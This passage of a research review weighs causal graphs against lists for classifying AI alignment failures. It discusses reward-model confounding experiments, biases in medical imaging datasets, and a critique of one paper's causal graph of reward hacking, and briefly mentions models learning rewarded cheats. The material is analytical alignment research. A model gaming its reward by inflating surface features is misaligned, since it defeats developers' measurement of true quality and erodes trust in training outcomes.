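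All three can produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. To judge which is most likely, the essay uses "implicit priors", such as a preference for simple motives, which are not in the graph. It notes that many current models probably finish training without learning certain cheats that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later piece by the same author, says the graph also leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motives, which might be the main influence on them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the three families as central but not exhaustive, so a graph doesn't guarantee a complete classification either.

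### An experiment with confounded preferences

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, used a graph to anticipate a failure in reward models and then tested for it. Companies often collect preferences from the same people who wrote the prompts. Medical experts may ask about obscure conditions and like answers full of jargon, while other people ask simpler questions and like plain answers. If C is the user's background or aim, the graph contains a fork:

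prompt ← C → preference

A reward model could then learn that jargon suits obscure questions, when in fact it suits experts.

In the experiment, C was the labeller's aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which labellers judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Other researchers had since added synthetic labels that applied each aim to the other set of prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar combined these with the original labels to make six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each, half for each aim. The sets differed in ρ, the probability that the type of prompt matched the aim. At ρ = 0.5, prompt type and aim were unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they always matched, as in the original dataset.

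They trained three kinds of reward model, which received the aim but not the type of prompt:

- Base: one network takes in the text and the aim together.
- Multihead: a network first builds a representation of the text alone, then passes it to one of two output networks, depending on the aim.
- Adversarial: this has the same structure as the multihead model, plus another network that tries to guess the aim from the representation. Training changes the representation to make the guess fail, which should remove clues to the type of prompt.

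The table gives the percentage of new comparisons for which each model predicted the right preference, averaged over five seeds. In mismatched comparisons, the aim does not match the type of prompt.

| ρ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
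| 0.6 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

As ρ rose from 0.5 to 1, every model did worse on mismatched comparisons and better on matched ones. A developer who tested only on data like the training set would therefore have seen an improvement.

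Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say both the multihead structure and adversarial training make the reward model more robust to confounding. Their results support this better for adversarial training. On mismatched comparisons, the multihead model's lead over the base model fell from a high of 2.9 points without confounding to 0.4 points at ρ = 0.9, so it seems to be better in general but not especially resistant to confounding. Adversarial training added only 0.8 points at ρ = 0.5 but 2.6 points at ρ = 0.9, as one would expect if it counteracts confounding.

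At ρ = 1, neither change helped, and both models did slightly worse than the base model on mismatched comparisons. The problem was that the training data contained no mismatched comparisons, not that there was a hidden common cause, since the models were already given the labeller's aim. Making one comparison in ten mismatched raised the adversarial model's accuracy on such comparisons by 5.4 points.

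The experiment is also evidence about the two-source account. Lowering ρ changed the data, and adversarial training changed the objective. But the multihead model had the same data and loss as the base model, and it made fewer errors on mismatched comparisons for every ρ below 1. The learner was therefore also a source of some of those errors.

In practice, developers usually don't know what each user is aiming for, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices. The mismatched labels in this experiment were synthetic, and the researchers did not train chatbots with the reward models.

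In a related experiment, they made two good qualities, truthfulness and following instructions, vary together in the training data. Real preferences depended on a weighted sum of the two, with three times as much weight on following instructions. To learn the weights, a model needs comparisons in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution with correlation r, the share of such comparisons is

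1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

The two qualities conflict in 50 per cent of comparisons when their correlation, r, is 0 and in about 14 per cent when r is 0.9. Accuracy on these conflicting comparisons fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent over the same range, although every training set contained 15,000 comparisons.

Ng and colleagues, who proved that a reward model can sometimes separate real value from irrelevant features, also tested a method based on their graph. They trained reward models on shoe reviews in which the positive ones mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size, then varied this pattern in testing. In the worst case, their method was right 60 per cent of the time and an ordinary reward model 31 per cent. However, a version that kept the irrelevant features still reached 55 per cent, so most of the gain in accuracy didn't come from separating them. The separation did reduce the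 model's reliance on colour and size, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15 on one measure.

### Dataset faults in medical imaging

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) uses causal graphs to sort faults in datasets, starting with the direction of the arrow between an image and its label. The test is whether digitally editing the image before anyone labels it could change the label. If a dermatologist labels a photograph of a mole "suspicious" by looking at it, editing the photograph could change the label, so the arrow runs from image to label. If the label is a biopsy result, editing the photograph would not change it. The disease causes both the biopsy result and the mole's appearance, and the paper treats the arrow as running from label to image.

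The causal direction between image and label affects which remedies for a shortage of labels are likely to work. Developers often add unlabelled images, hoping that similar images will form natural groups. These groups may contain information about the labels if the label causes the image. When the image causes the label, they should in theory contain no information about how the label depends on the image, though Castro and colleagues say that unlabelled images may still help in practice by making an imperfect model less variable.

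The graph also shows where a dataset may be unrepresentative. Doctors send patients for a biopsy only if a mole looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsy results has selection bias. A model trained on high-resolution brain scans of mostly older patients may have a different problem in a clinic with ordinary scanners and younger patients. Sometimes the graph is hard to draw. A label taken from a radiologist's report may depend on blood tests the radiologist saw as well as on the image.

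Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, classify the ways a patient's group, such as age, sex or race, can become linked to a diagnosis in the training data:

- Prevalence disparity: the path runs from the group to how common the disease is in the data.
- Presentation disparity: it runs from the group to how the disease looks in the image.
- Annotation disparity: it runs from the group to how doctors label the image.

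They argue that each calls for a different response. Suppose doctors have labelled 20 per cent of one group's scans as diseased and 10 per cent of another's. If the second group is healthier, a model should learn the difference. If doctors miss half of the second group's cases, the true rate is 20 per cent in both groups, and a model that learned the difference would continue the underdiagnosis. The labels could be identical in both situations, so more data of the same kind would not help distinguish them.

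Correctly identifying the causal path isn't enough to choose a remedy, because two prevalence disparities can need different ones. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a model that predicts outcomes from brain scans should use signs of age. In a dataset of skin lesions, race may be associated with disease only because some groups have less access to clinics, and the model should ignore it. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the path would still exist in an unbiased setting, but they accept that this requires ethical judgement as well as medical knowledge.

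Adversarial training, which makes a model discard information about the group, may be suitable for the skin lesions but would make the Alzheimer's model worse. It can also do harm when the disease looks different in different groups, because removing signs of the group may remove signs of the disease. Jones and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why adversarial training reduced accuracy on a benchmark. They know of no general remedy for unfair presentation disparities except collecting better data. In the preference experiment, a later test of adversarial training in another field, its success also depended on what the training data contained.

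A list can include some of the same distinctions. Suresh and Guttag had already separated a model that needs more examples of women from one whose labels underrate them. The graph also shows the path by which the fault reaches the model, so researchers can check whether a proposed remedy would block that path. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (2025) repeats the main warning, that every method for measuring or reducing bias depends on causal assumptions, including ethical ones about which paths to keep.

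### A missing arrow in a graph of reward hacking

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that hallucination, reward hacking and failures under distribution shift all come from a single weakness, the inability to tell correlation from causation. For reward hacking, the paper gives this graph:

D → X → Ŷ ← U → Y

D is the model's response, and X is its surface features, such as length or bullet points. Ŷ is the reward model's score, Y is the true preference that developers want to satisfy, and U is the unobserved aspects of that preference. Maximizing Ŷ leads the model to manipulate X without improving Y.

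But the graph has no directed path from D to Y. This implies that no response can affect the true preference, so even a perfect reward model would be useless. The experiment by Wen and colleagues contradicts this, because their model gave more correct answers when they rewarded true correctness.

The missing path also undermines the proposed remedy. Fokoué recommends an instrumental variable Z, meaning something random that changes the response and affects the true preference only through the response's quality. The effect of the response is then

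Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. In the graph, D and Y are independent, because the only path between them passes through the collider Ŷ. If Z acts only on D, then Z and Y are independent as well, and the formula gives zero in a large sample however good the responses are.

The instrument Fokoué proposes is a set of randomly assigned templates that fix a response's format independently of its content. These templates change the surface features and leave the quality alone, but the method requires the reverse. The formula also needs measurements of Y, the true preference. If developers could measure that reliably, they could use it as the reward.

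On a charitable reading, the graph shows only the moment of hacking, when the model has stopped improving anything except the surface of its responses. That would be a reasonable picture of the failure, but nobody could use it to estimate how much improving the responses would help.

A more useful graph would divide the response into substance and style:

- substance → Y
- substance → Ŷ ← style

Suppose Y equals the substance, Ŷ equals the substance plus half the style, and the same effort adds either 1 unit of substance or 3 units of style. Improving the style raises Ŷ by 1.5 and improving the substance raises it by 1, so training favours style. If the developers reduce the weight on style from 0.5 to 0.2, improving the style adds only 0.6, so training favours substance and Y rises, an improvement that the original graph does not allow for.

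This example counts both for and against graphs. Fokoué's graph looks technical but leaves out the relationship developers care about most. The omission is easy to find, though, because a missing arrow is a definite claim that readers can check. If the paper had only listed "reward hacking" as a type of failure, the assumption would have been much harder to notice.

### Whether graphs are a better classification

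Causal graphs do best on the test of remedy, because once someone has marked the faulty arrow, they can look for a way to remove it or block the path, as with the recommender and the skin lesions. Graphs can also cover causes outside training, since anyone can add a node for an operator's attention or a company's decision to release a model. But this coverage counts for little, because a graph that can be extended to fit any case doesn't rule anything out.

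Graphs also reduce some old disputes to matters of wording. Coders who have to choose between data and objective may disagree about preference labels, but on a graph they can both mark the arrow from the evaluator to the judgements. They may still draw the graph itself differently, since one person might treat the order of the training examples as part of the data and another as part of the learning method.

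The need for causal knowledge is a serious limitation, but AI developers have an advantage over epidemiologists because they can retrain a model with one thing changed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, for example, could set ρ to any value they chose. Such experiments are expensive for the largest models and may come too late for a system already in use, but developers can often test a causal arrow on a smaller model.

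The greater difficulty is that a graph doesn't specify which behaviour is right. Everitt and colleagues describe two response incentives with the same structure. A response incentive on race in a university's predictor is a reason for concern, but one on a shutdown button is desirable, because the system should react when somebody presses it.

Epidemiologists usually start by naming the effect they want to estimate, which gives them a standard for judging whether a result is biased. Alignment researchers often have no such quantity. "What the user would prefer" can mean the preference right after reading an answer or a month later, and the same graph might show a fault under one meaning but not the other. The comparison with epidemiology is much closer where developers can define the target, as they can for correct sums or programs.

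No published study seems to have compared graphs with lists as ways to classify alignment failures. The evidence for graphs comes from examples and from methods that use graphs, and neither shows that two people would draw the same graph from the same report. A comparison would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could plant known faults in small models, as Egashira and colleagues did with their checkers, and give the same records to coders who use either a list or a graph. They could then measure how well the coders agree, how often they identify the planted fault, and whether the remedy they choose works when the model is retrained. They should also record how long each method takes, since reviewers using ROBINS-I sometimes needed hours for a single paper.
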